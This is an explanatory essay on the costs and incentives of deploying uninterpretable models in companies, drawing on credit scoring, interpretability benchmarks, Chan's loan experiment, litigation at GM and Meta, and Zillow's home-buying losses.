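# Who within a company bears the cost of deploying uninterpretable models

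## What does it cost a company not to understand its own model?

Companies use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, what an insurance policy costs and which patient a nurse should check first. Staff can follow some of these models line by line, but others are so complicated or closely guarded that the people responsible for them cannot explain a model's decisions. The gains and losses from using such a model fall on different people: shareholders and executives, the engineers who build it, the staff who check it or use it daily, and customers. Customers here include anyone outside the company the model makes decisions about, such as a rejected loan applicant.

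### Scorecards, boosted trees and explanations after the fact

An *interpretable model* is simple enough in form that a person can follow how the inputs produce the output. The classic case in lending is the scorecard. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 600 points, takes off 40 for a missed payment in the past year and 60 for a card balance above 80 percent of the limit, and lends at 560 or more. An applicant with both marks gets 500 points and a refusal. A clerk can see why, and can also see that paying down the card would bring the score to exactly 560. Behind a scorecard usually stands a logistic regression, which sets the log-odds of default (p is the probability of default) equal to a weighted sum of the inputs:

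log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d

In a logistic regression, one more unit of an input changes the log-odds by that input's weight, whatever the other inputs are. The online chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* says regulators accept such models without a separate explanation because this relationship is so direct.

A model is *opaque*, or uninterpretable, when the people responsible for it cannot understand why it produced a given output. Gradient-boosted trees, a common choice in credit, add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The effect of a card balance can then depend on payment history, the age of the credit file and several other things at once. The lender can see that our applicant has an 11 percent predicted chance of default and that the cutoff is 7 percent, but nobody can read off why the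 prediction is that high.

A *post hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. In lending it is usually a feature attribution, which divides a prediction among the inputs. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to share a team's winnings among its players. Suppose the average prediction for a comparison group is 5 percent. Giving the average person our applicant's card balance raises the prediction to 7 percent, and then adding the missed payment raises it to 11, so the balance contributes 2 points and the missed payment 4. In the opposite order, the missed payment raises the prediction from 5 to 6 percent and the balance raises it from 6 to 11. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders, so the balance gets 3.5 points and the missed payment 2.5, which add up to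 the 6-point difference between the applicant's prediction and the group average.

Attributions can mislead even when their sum is exact. A loan officer who subtracts 3.5 points for a paid-down card expects 7.5 percent and another refusal. The model would output 6 percent, and the applicant would get the loan. The officer's estimate is wrong because the two inputs reinforce each other, and the attribution assigns half of their joint effect to each.

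*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) shows that the leading factor behind a score can also change with the comparison group, even when the applicant and the model stay the same. Ballegeer and Bogaert (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations*, found that credit models built to account for the cost of each individual mistake were more cost-efficient but gave less stable attributions, especially where one outcome was much rarer than the other. The general reason for caution, given by Rudin (2018) in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so nobody would need the original.

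*Legibility* is broader than interpretability. It is the degree to which people in the company can find out by any means, including running tests, reading old records and asking the person who built it, why a model behaves as it does.

### Where the opacity comes from

Mathematics is only one source of opacity. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) build on Jenna Burrell's classification, distinguishing opacity caused by the mismatch between machine and human reasoning from deliberate concealment for commercial reasons. They add "unwitting opacity", which occurs when the people who design, deploy and use a system do not think to record what they did.

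A model's opacity may have little to do with its mathematics. Rudin thinks, judging from the documentation of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, that people could follow the model if the company published it. A more mundane cause of opacity is lost knowledge. An engineer drops a variable for a good reason and then leaves, or a sales department applies a score to a kind of borrower the modelling team never meant it for. Cobbe and colleagues point out that problems with a decision often begin with such purposes and assumptions, outside the model.

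These sources accumulate when several companies share the work. The *developer* builds the model, the *vendor* sells it and the *deployer* uses it in its business, though one company can be all three. When the vendor and deployer are separate companies, the deployer doesn't know what the vendor keeps as a trade secret. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) warn that third-party models make it even harder for a bank to meet its supervisors' rules on model risk management, the procedures by which it lists, tests, approves and monitors its models.

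Switching to an interpretable model and documenting its design choices solve different problems. A lender could replace its boosted trees with a scorecard and still not know why the card-balance threshold is 80 percent if nobody recorded the reason.

### What opacity adds to the cost of error

The cost of opacity is what a company and its customers lose, beyond the cost of the error itself, because nobody can see why the model went wrong. Every model makes errors, and some of the losses would occur even if the model were well understood. For example, a lender using a scorecard will refuse some people who would have repaid, and it loses their business whether or not anyone can read the scorecard.

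Suppose a pricing mistake in a lender's model loses $50,000 a month. Staff who understood the model would find the mistake after two months, but staff who don't understand it take eight. The lack of understanding therefore costs the lender $300,000 on top of the $100,000 it would have lost anyway. The loss grows if the first repair fails because an attribution identified the wrong input, and grows further if an applicant or a supervisor asks the lender to defend its decisions and it cannot.

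There is some evidence for each part of this, though more from cases and warnings than from measurements. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report insurance supervisors' concern that an insurer may underprice risks and not notice until the losses reach its profits and balance sheet. On repairs, *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reviews studies of data scientists who consult several explanation methods at once. When the methods disagree, the data scientists have no reliable way to choose and tend to favour whichever fits their intuition. Rudin adds that a team with an opaque model and an explanation model has two models to troubleshoot. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality predictions from the company BreezoMeter that rated the air as good while people found ash on their cars. Rudin comments that outsiders will never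 learn why the predictions rated the air as good.

In another of Rudin's examples, a neural network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which marked the type of machine and had no medical content. Rudin argues that this could not have gone unnoticed in an interpretable model, but the researchers did notice it in an opaque one. Testing and monitoring catch some errors in either kind of model, and a rise in defaults shows up in a lender's accounts whichever kind it uses. Opacity should therefore cost a company most where outcomes arrive late or never. For example, a lender does not find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

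### The price of legibility

Understanding a model also has a cost. Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take significant computing and expert time, and that many organisations employ nobody with the training to build them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those that explicitly search for the sparsest model took much longer to train. In classification tasks, such as sorting likely defaulters from the rest, it also found no stable ranking of methods and no reliable way to predict the best one from the features of the data, so a company has to try several.

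Customers can bear some of the harm. A policy letter from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE describes lenders who, faced with unpredictable disclosure duties, simplify their models and narrow their lending criteria to avoid contested cases. Some borrowers then pay the wrong price and others get no loan. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that where opaque models perform better, a bank with adequate safeguards may manage its risks and serve its clients better by using them.

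How strong that case is depends on how much accuracy a company gives up when it insists on a model it can read.

### Rudin's argument of 2018

Rudin argued that a company often gives up no accuracy by using an interpretable model. She called the idea of a necessary trade-off between the two a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs, which is mostly what lenders and hospitals hold. Her main example was a three-rule model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

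She also thought that the usual comparison was unfair to interpretable models because it holds the dataset fixed. In her own work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when the team could interpret the results, find faults in the data and repeat the process.

Rudin argued that companies sell complicated models even where simple ones do well because a vendor can charge for each prediction from a secret model, while there is no clear business in selling three rules that fit on an index card. She proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody be allowed to deploy an opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin acknowledged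 that the mandate, if applied too broadly, could drive companies out of fields where machine learning might do some good.

### The accuracy gap in tables of data

The evidence since then supports her claim less well, though not uniformly. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) set up a running benchmark of 51 datasets, picked by hand from 1,053. It ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means an expected win in about ten of eleven comparisons. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 99 entries as of late 2026, four of which span the range from opaque to readable. The last column gives the average percentage by which the error would fall after switching to the best method for each dataset.

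| Method | Can a person follow it? | Elo | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained neural network | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost, tuned boosted trees | No | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Largely | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model | Yes | 988 | 33.8% |

An explainable boosting machine learns a separate curve for each input and adds the curves up, so a person can inspect them one at a time. Its TabArena rating implies that it loses to boosted trees about seven times in ten, but usually by little. The gap between both of them and pretrained networks, a type of model that hardly existed when Rudin wrote, is much wider. Rudin's objection to static datasets applies fully to TabArena, which also leaves out data that shift over time, such as a lender's.

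The accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models varies a great deal from task to task. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that an interpretable model, the explainable boosting machine, practically tied with its best opaque rival, scoring 0.843 to the rival's 0.844. The interpretable model took a tenth of a second to score 88,413 people, while the rival took 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) suggests that the gap varies because models that add up separate effects fall behind where many inputs act jointly but keep up elsewhere, particularly on small datasets.

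Credit scoring seems to fall in between. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) used data on Taiwanese card holders to measure how often a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Logistic regression did so about 72 percent of the time and boosted trees about 77.5 percent. A hybrid, in which boosted trees correct the logistic score, closed the gap. But the readable logistic part accounted for at least nine tenths of the prediction in only 6.3 percent of cases.

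The hybrid model used East African survey data to predict who has a bank account. The share of predictions that relied heavily on its opaque part was 18 percentage points higher for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points higher for people with little schooling than for those with more. Some of these gaps come from the readability formula, which tends to count a prediction as readable when the logistic part gives a high probability. Even so, a company's model can be readable on average but hardly readable for its poorest customers.

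On these figures, whether Rudin's mandate applies would depend on how small a gap counts as no gap. Her weaker proposal is easier to defend, because a company cannot know the size of the gap on its own data until someone has built both models.

### The accuracy gap in language models

A simple scorecard can't replace a language model, so researchers have instead tried to build networks whose inner parts are easier to follow. How much performance this sacrifices depends on how far they separate those parts. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) separated the internal streams of a very small model, with 29 million parameters. Full separation raised the model's prediction loss by 8 percent, and a milder version raised it by 2.5 percent.

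In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a model's connections to zero, leaving about one in a thousand in the sparsest cases. The part of the network that performs a simple task, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code, was roughly sixteen times smaller than in an ordinary model of equal quality. Understanding each of the three parts they studied by hand still took about a day of a researcher's work. They judged such models "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the method as requiring a lot of computing and hard to scale.

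A more hopeful result comes from Guide Labs, a company that designs language models to be interpretable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model that routes much of its output through a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts. It came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from less training, and it did not grow with scale in their experiments. But the comparison was with small open models, which are far from the strongest on the market. The design makes the model more legible, but nobody can follow eight billion parameters from input to output, so it is still not interpretable in the sense that a scorecard is.

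A company that wants the most capable language model has to accept an opaque one. It can only decide how much to spend on finding out what the model does.

### Who pays first and who pays in the end

The first person to take a loss may not be the one who ends up with it. If a lender's model underprices risky loans, the lender's own funds absorb the defaults, so shareholders pay first. The lender can then raise its rates, which makes careful borrowers cover part of the loss. It can also cut the bonuses of the executives who approved the model, unless they have already collected them and left, or try to recover money from the vendor, if the contract allows. Meanwhile, the engineers spend weeks looking for a cause, and the validation staff, who check models they did not build, have to explain why they passed this one.

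When a model wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant goes without it immediately, but the lender faces consequences only if someone discovers the mistake and can hold it accountable. Front-line staff have to defend the decision without being able to explain it. Making the model understandable also burdens both the company and borrowers. The company pays for the analyst's time, and a less accurate scorecard may turn away a borrower whom the opaque model would have accepted.

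Rudin saw a conflict of responsibility here, and compared it to that of the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis. In her example, a prisoner is held years too long because someone mistyped an entry in a complicated risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

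## Why would people inside a company choose a model nobody can explain?

People often choose such a model because it predicts better. But a model can help the people who choose it while hurting their company, or help the company while hurting its customers. Like the seller in Rudin's prison example, employees can profit from a model without being held responsible for its mistakes, because companies reward them for results that show up quickly and can rarely make them repay a loss.

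### Early gains and late losses

When a lender's modelling team wants to replace a scorecard with boosted trees, it can first run both on last year's loans and report how much more the lender would have earned with the trees. Within a year of the switch, the extra profit appears in the accounts, and a manager can credit it to the team and pay them a bonus.

The losses are harder to attribute to anyone. A flaw that nobody understands may do no damage until the economy weakens or a new kind of borrower applies, and by then some of the people who built the model have changed jobs. Others supplied the data, signed the approval or extended the model to a new product, so each can blame someone else. General Motors had this problem with a faulty ignition switch, an ordinary mechanical part. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Anton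 Valukas, the lawyer who investigated for the company, who wrote that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not work out who had made the decisions.

Employees also can't lose more than they have. A lender can give a team lead a share of a $4 million gain, but it can't collect the same share of a $50 million loss from someone whose main assets are a house and a pension. At worst, the lead usually loses the job and some future earnings.

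Yoo and Giannetti's *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability* uses a simple economic model to show what it would take to remove the problem through pay alone. In the model, a client hires a developer but cannot see how much effort the developer puts into making a system behave ethically. The client can still get the right amount of effort by letting the developer keep everything the system earns, minus a fixed fee, so that the developer gains from every improvement and loses from every failure. This only works if the developer doesn't mind risk and can afford to pay when things go badly, and few employees meet either condition. Companies can partly reproduce this incentive by delaying bonuses or by using clawbacks, which let them take back pay when the work behind it later causes losses.

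### A worked example

In this invented example, an opaque model earns a lender $4 million a year more than an interpretable one would. Each year it has a 4 percent chance of a serious failure, which would cost the lender $50 million and its customers $100 million. For simplicity, the interpretable model never fails this way, and customers gain nothing from the opaque model's better predictions.

Failures cost the firm $2 million a year on average, which is 4 percent of $50 million. The firm therefore expects to gain $2 million a year from the opaque model. Its customers have an expected loss of $4 million a year, so the firm and its customers together have an expected loss of $2 million a year.

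The team lead who proposes the model gets 5 percent of the extra profit, or $200,000 a year. If the model fails, there is a 50 percent chance that the firm blames the lead, who would then lose $1 million in present and future pay. That risk costs the lead an average of $20,000 a year (4 percent of 50 percent of $1 million), leaving an expected gain of $180,000. A compliance officer, who checks that the firm follows the law, runs the same risk of blame but gets no bonus, and so has an expected loss of $20,000 a year.

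The last column of the table shows how likely a failure can be before each party would do better with the interpretable model.

| Party | Yearly gain | Loss after a failure | Expected yearly result | Better off with the opaque model if the yearly chance of failure is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm and customers together | $4 million | $150 million | −$2 million | below 2.7% |
| Firm | $4 million | $50 million | +$2 million | below 8% |
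| Team lead | $200,000 | $1 million, half the time | +$180,000 | below 40% |
| Compliance officer | none | $1 million, half the time | −$20,000 | never |

If the chance of failure is between 2.7 and 8 percent, the firm profits at its customers' expense. Between 8 and 40 percent, the firm loses money on the model too, but the lead still benefits. Shareholders would then want to stop the lead, but they would need to know the chance of failure, which the lead's own team is usually best placed to estimate.

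The compliance officer's incentives are wrong in the other direction. Below 2.7 percent, the opaque model is worth having even after counting the harm to customers, yet the officer would be safer blocking it. A company that blames its compliance staff for failures and gives them no credit for good models should expect them to reject some good models.

The firm's own choice changes if it has to compensate its customers. If it pays a share s of their $100 million loss, its expected yearly result in millions of dollars is

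4 − 0.04 × (50 + 100s) = 2 − 4s

The firm's gain from choosing the opaque model falls to zero when s, the share of its customers' loss that it bears, is one half. Above that share, the firm does better with the interpretable model. The lead still expects to gain $180,000 from the opaque one unless the firm also changes how it pays bonuses.

The lead may also change jobs before the model fails. The model has an 88 percent chance (0.96 cubed) of getting through three years without a failure, so a lead who leaves after three years will probably collect $600,000 in bonuses and never see anything go wrong. Even after ten years without a failure, the firm could hardly tell whether its model had a 4 percent yearly chance of failure or a 1 percent chance, because the first kind would last that long 66 percent of the time and the second about 90 percent.

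The firm could have specialists study the model. Suppose they could understand it well enough to halve the chance of failure, at a cost of $500,000 a year. The firm's expected gain would rise from $2 million to $2.5 million, and the combined result for the firm and its customers would go from a loss of $2 million to a gain of $500,000. The best choice for everyone together is therefore the opaque model with the extra study. The lead is in the best position to ask for that study. But if the firm deducts its cost from the profit used to set the lead's bonus, the lead would lose $25,000 in bonus and save only $10,000 in expected blame.

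All this depends on the numbers. If blame were certain and cost the lead $5 million, the lead would give up on the model at a 4 percent chance of failure, well before the firm would. People also care about things other than money, such as doing their work properly and not hurting anyone. Researchers can test whether pay changes how much people want to know about a model.

### Chan's loan experiment

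Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, ran such a test in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026). Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and decided on real loans of $10,000. Chan recruited them all online, and Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, gives their number as 2,512. Participants looked at pairs of unemployed borrowers who needed money for living expenses. An AI model put one borrower's chance of default below 10 percent and the other's above 90 percent. Participants could follow the model and fund only the safer borrower, or override it and fund both.

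Chan's preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), describes how participants' decisions could have real consequences. If he drew a participant's response at random, that response alone would determine what the lender did. He planned to exclude anyone who failed a comprehension question about this rule.

Chan randomly split the participants into two groups. One group got a fixed bonus of $0.50 and the other got $1.00 if the loan was repaid, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary by the research library Altiorem. Some participants always saw an explanation of the model's rating, some never did and others could choose. Of those who could choose, some got a hint that the model might have used financial factors and others that it might have used demographic ones. The fullest explanation was a Shapley attribution that included the borrower's race and gender.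 For comparison, Chan also ran a version that replaced these with whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even.

*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80 percent of participants chose to see the model's risk scores when they had the option, but only about 45 percent chose to see an explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the scores. They were also more likely to avoid the explanation, by 8.8 percentage points (a relative increase of 19.5 percent) according to Altiorem's summary. The Harvard institute reports a gap of about 10 points in one condition that drew attention to fairness.

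The gap almost vanished when phone numbers replaced race and gender. This is the most informative comparison in the experiment, because participants who only wanted to save time would have skipped the explanations about phone numbers too. In the November 2025 abstract, reproduced in the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), Chan wrote that the effect "disappeared" when he hid demographics or framed the explanation as purely financial, but he used the slightly more cautious "faded" in the later version.

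Seeing that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating made participants 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem's figures imply a rise from about 18 to about 26 percent. Differences in how accurate participants thought the model was did not explain the increase. Participants with a repayment bonus could therefore skip the explanation to avoid having to choose between the money and a clear conscience.

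The lender might have been happy with this. A participant who overrode the model was funding someone whose predicted chance of default was over 90 percent, so the repayment bonus encouraged people to act in the lender's financial interest. Funding both borrowers was also not obviously the right decision. The experiment measures whether people avoid an uncomfortable fact, not what they should do once they know it.

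Other people disapproved of this avoidance. Chan let participants reduce someone else's bonus at a small cost to themselves. According to Altiorem, they took 13.3 percent of earnings from people on the repayment bonus who had accepted biased recommendations, and the penalties were 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part.

In a second experiment, where fairness was not at issue, people still undervalued explanations. Participants had to predict whether a past borrower had repaid a loan. The model had labelled the loan high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because the rating was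 probably too harsh if it was based on the gap, and there was little reason to discount it if it was based on something else. Instead, the amount participants would pay fell by 25.6 percent. It rose, by 23.7 percent, only when Chan walked them through this reasoning.

Even an employee with no reason to avoid an explanation may not ask for one. A loan officer who has met the applicant has information that the model lacks, and may conclude that an explanation would add nothing, although it would show which of the officer's facts the model hadn't used.

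### From an online experiment to a company

Chan assigned the bonuses at random, so the difference in avoidance must come from the bonuses rather than from who received them. This is strong evidence that pay can make people less willing to look at an explanation, but much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a company. Chan's participants were strangers making decisions over a dollar or less, with no manager, no career at the lender and no auditor who might later ask what they had known. A real loan officer has much more money at stake but also more to fear from being caught. The participants also only had to accept or refuse an existing explanation, whereas a company has to decide whether to pay for one.

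Paying people for results can make them more careful about relying on a model. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the reward for a correct answer went up, participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. Explanations helped more when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. The paper concludes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit they expect.

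The two results are compatible because checking the AI's answer in the maze could only help a participant earn the reward, whereas the explanation in Chan's experiment could turn a participant against the decision that paid best. If this reading is right, a bonus for accurate predictions should encourage a modelling team to look for errors that lower the measured accuracy, and discourage it from looking for problems that would take the model out of use. Most errors that affect customers but never appear in the team's figures are problems of this second kind.

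There is less evidence from real lenders, but it supports the same conclusion. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a company that lends to small businesses and whose loan officers decide using an AI model's recommendations. The officers added more to profits when a decision depended on information that is hard to quantify, and less when their interests conflicted more with the company's. *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. That suggests a company can get staff to examine a model more critically by asking them to. A regulator's interests can also conflict with those of the company as a whole, and *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) argues that the regulator should demand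 explanations of specifically the features where such a conflict is likely.

### When knowledge creates liability

The company has good reason to want the model studied, even if the team lead doesn't, but the law can weaken that reason. Many legal claims depend partly on what a company knew and when. A company that never investigates its model has no internal memo describing a flaw. Such a memo helps a customer prove that the company knew about the flaw, can make the company's conduct look worse to a jury, and puts pressure on the company to repair the flaw or warn people.

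Suppose a court would make the invented lender pay 20 percent of its customers' losses if nobody at the firm knew the model was dangerous, and 60 percent if documents show that somebody did. Without the $500,000 study, the opaque model earns the firm an expected $1.2 million a year. The study would raise that to $2.1 million if it had no effect on the firm's share of the losses, but to only $1.3 million if it left a record that tripled that share. The record would therefore cut the study's net benefit from $900,000 a year to $100,000, and if the study cost more than $600,000, the firm would earn more without it. Customers would still gain from the study, since it halves their chance of being hurt.

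A company lawyer who discourages an inquiry may be giving sound advice about legal exposure. The lawyer's job is to limit that exposure, and nobody is likely to credit the lawyer with preventing a failure by allowing the inquiry.

### General Motors and Meta

The best-documented cases show how fear of litigation affects what employees write down and whom they tell, though these cases concern products in general rather than the choice between opaque and interpretable models.

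General Motors took more than a decade to report an ignition switch defect that it blamed for 13 deaths, and it recalled 2.6 million cars, according to Michigan Public (2014). Valukas, who investigated the defect, interviewed 230 employees and found what the company's chief executive, Mary Barra, called "a pattern of incompetence and neglect". Some employees told him they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. Investigators found no such order, so these employees seem to have acted on that belief alone.

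GM had also taught its staff to write cautiously. *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* (ABA Journal) describes a 2008 training presentation that advised employees to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design". Such wording may look better in court, but it also makes dangerous faults harder for engineers to find in old records. Car parts become less legible as a result, which is the same kind of loss that comes with a model nobody can explain.

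In October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled on four internal Meta documents in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a lawsuit over the mental health of teenagers who use Meta's platforms. Williams wrote that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research to reduce the company's potential liability. Two of the documents concerned findings about how vulnerable teenagers are at their stage of development, which the lawyers feared government investigators could use.

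Confidential legal advice normally stays out of court. Williams applied an exception for advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause to think this had happened, and said she was not being asked to decide whether it had. Engadget reported in *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* that Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

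According to evidence at a trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, Instagram staff had prepared slides on teenage safety in 2023 for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Engadget reports in *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'* that the slides showed content about suicide, self-injury and eating disorders reaching a disproportionately teenage audience. A company lawyer told the staff to remove such figures to "limit" Mosseri's "exposure to this information". In a chat quoted by MLex (2026), one employee guessed that the lawyers did not want "a paper trail" leading to executives who might have to testify.

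Mosseri testified that he had not known about the exchange and that it made sense for the people preparing the document to want it to be accurate, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). If the messages mean what they appear to mean, Meta employees had the figures but could not change the product on their own, and the executive who could have changed it did not see them.

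Companies can have more innocent reasons for keeping research private. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that outsiders misinterpret and misrepresent such work, as he had seen after a well-known leak. That is a reason not to publish findings, but it does not explain why a lawyer would keep them from the head of Instagram.

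### Ignorance as negligence

The usual reply is that a company gains little by staying ignorant, because the law can hold it responsible for what it should have known. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, which can include testing a product and following up on warning signs. In the spring of 2026, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing apps that harmed young people and failing to warn about the dangers, and awarded a young user and her mother $6 million, Good Morning America reports. Both companies said they would appeal.

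If courts treated avoidable ignorance as severely as knowledge, the hypothetical lender would pay 60 percent of its customers' losses whether or not it had studied the model. The opaque model would then lose the firm $400,000 a year without the study and earn $1.3 million a year with the study. The firm would have a strong financial reason to pay for the study, and if the study were impossible, it would go back to the interpretable model.

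Trying to avoid a paper trail can also leave written evidence. The messages about Mosseri's slides were evidence at the Oakland trial, and Meta settled during the trial's second week. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), Meta agreed to pay up to $16.7 billion without admitting liability, and some of that amount depends on what other social media companies do. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much the messages contributed to that sum.

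Courts disagree on how far lawyers can shield such discussions. In July 2026, the appeals court in Washington refused to overturn Williams's order (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). In California, a federal magistrate judge held that lawyers' messages urging changes to a slide deck were protected, although Meta had to hand over the original deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). The judge at the Oakland trial took a narrower view, saying that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice, which legal privilege does not protect (Daily Journal, *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight*, 2026).

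The threat of a negligence claim is probably weaker for opaque models than for ignition switches. A customer who claims that a company should have investigated has to show roughly what the investigation would have found. An engineer can take a switch apart years later and show that a simple test would have revealed the fault. A lender with an opaque model can argue that no available method would have found the flaw in time, and if most of its competitors don't study their models either, its ignorance looks normal. That argument gets harder to make as methods for examining models become cheaper and more common.

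Even if a court rejects it, the firm will usually pay the damages. The team lead in the example still has at most $1 million to lose, and may have left the firm years ago.

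## What do shareholders and executives pay, and how much can they pass on?

When a firm pays damages, the money comes out of what its shareholders own. Executives lose too if they hold shares or have bonuses that depend on profit. Both groups can pass part of the loss to a vendor or an insurer, and to the firm's creditors if it goes bankrupt.

### How a loss moves through the accounts

Suppose the invented lender's model has underpriced a group of loans. The lender first takes a *write-down*, lowering the loans' value in its accounts to what it now expects to collect, and that quarter's profit falls by the same amount. A regulator's fine may follow a year or two later. Lawsuits usually take longest, and under US accounting rules a company records the cost of a lawsuit only when a loss is probable and the company can estimate the amount.

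The share price moves sooner, because investors estimate all of these costs at once, along with the failure's effect on future profits. Adding the fall in the share price to the write-down would therefore count some of the loss twice. The price can also fall by more than the losses that ever appear in the accounts if investors decide they had trusted the model too much.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow runs property websites in the United States. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes directly from owners, renovated them and resold them, using an algorithm to help set its offers. Michigan Public reported that the business bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032.

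On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing the business. It wrote down its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to get back. It predicted a further loss of $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter. The homes division lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, while the division that includes Zillow's advertising business made $130 million. The company had $3.2 billion in cash and investments, enough to absorb the loss.

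Zillow also cut a quarter of its staff. KSL's *Zillow to exit its home buying business, cut 25% of staff* reports about 2,000 jobs lost, but Michigan Public gives a lower figure for the workforce, a quarter of which is about 1,600.

Investors sued two weeks after the announcement. According to their law firm, they alleged that Zillow and some of its executives had misled them about how many homes it was buying and how accurately it priced them (Hagens Berman, 2026). Zillow spent years contesting whether the investors could sue as a group. It lost in the trial court in 2024 and on appeal in 2025, and on 5 October 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case (docket for *Zillow Group, Inc. v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026). Three weeks later Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million in cash to settle (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The deal still needed a judge's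 approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

The settlement covers people who bought Zillow shares between 5 August and 2 November 2021. Someone who bought in 2019 and never sold, or who first bought in 2025, gets nothing from it and helps pay for it as a part-owner of Zillow. An investor who constantly trades the shares of many companies receives money from some settlements and helps pay for others, so over time their loss is mostly the lawyers' fees.

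Defenders of these lawsuits answer that the suits deter executives from misleading investors, but deterrence is weaker when the executives don't pay. Zillow's investors sued three executives as well as the company (*Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc*, Ninth Circuit, 2025), but the company announced that it would pay.

### How much of Zillow's loss came from opacity?

Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, blamed the end of its home-buying business on "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". In its letter to shareholders, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, the company added that the business could make steady profits only at a size that would need too much capital and make earnings too volatile. Neither explanation depends on anyone failing to understand the algorithm, since a simple formula that everyone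 understands can also miss a turn in the housing market.

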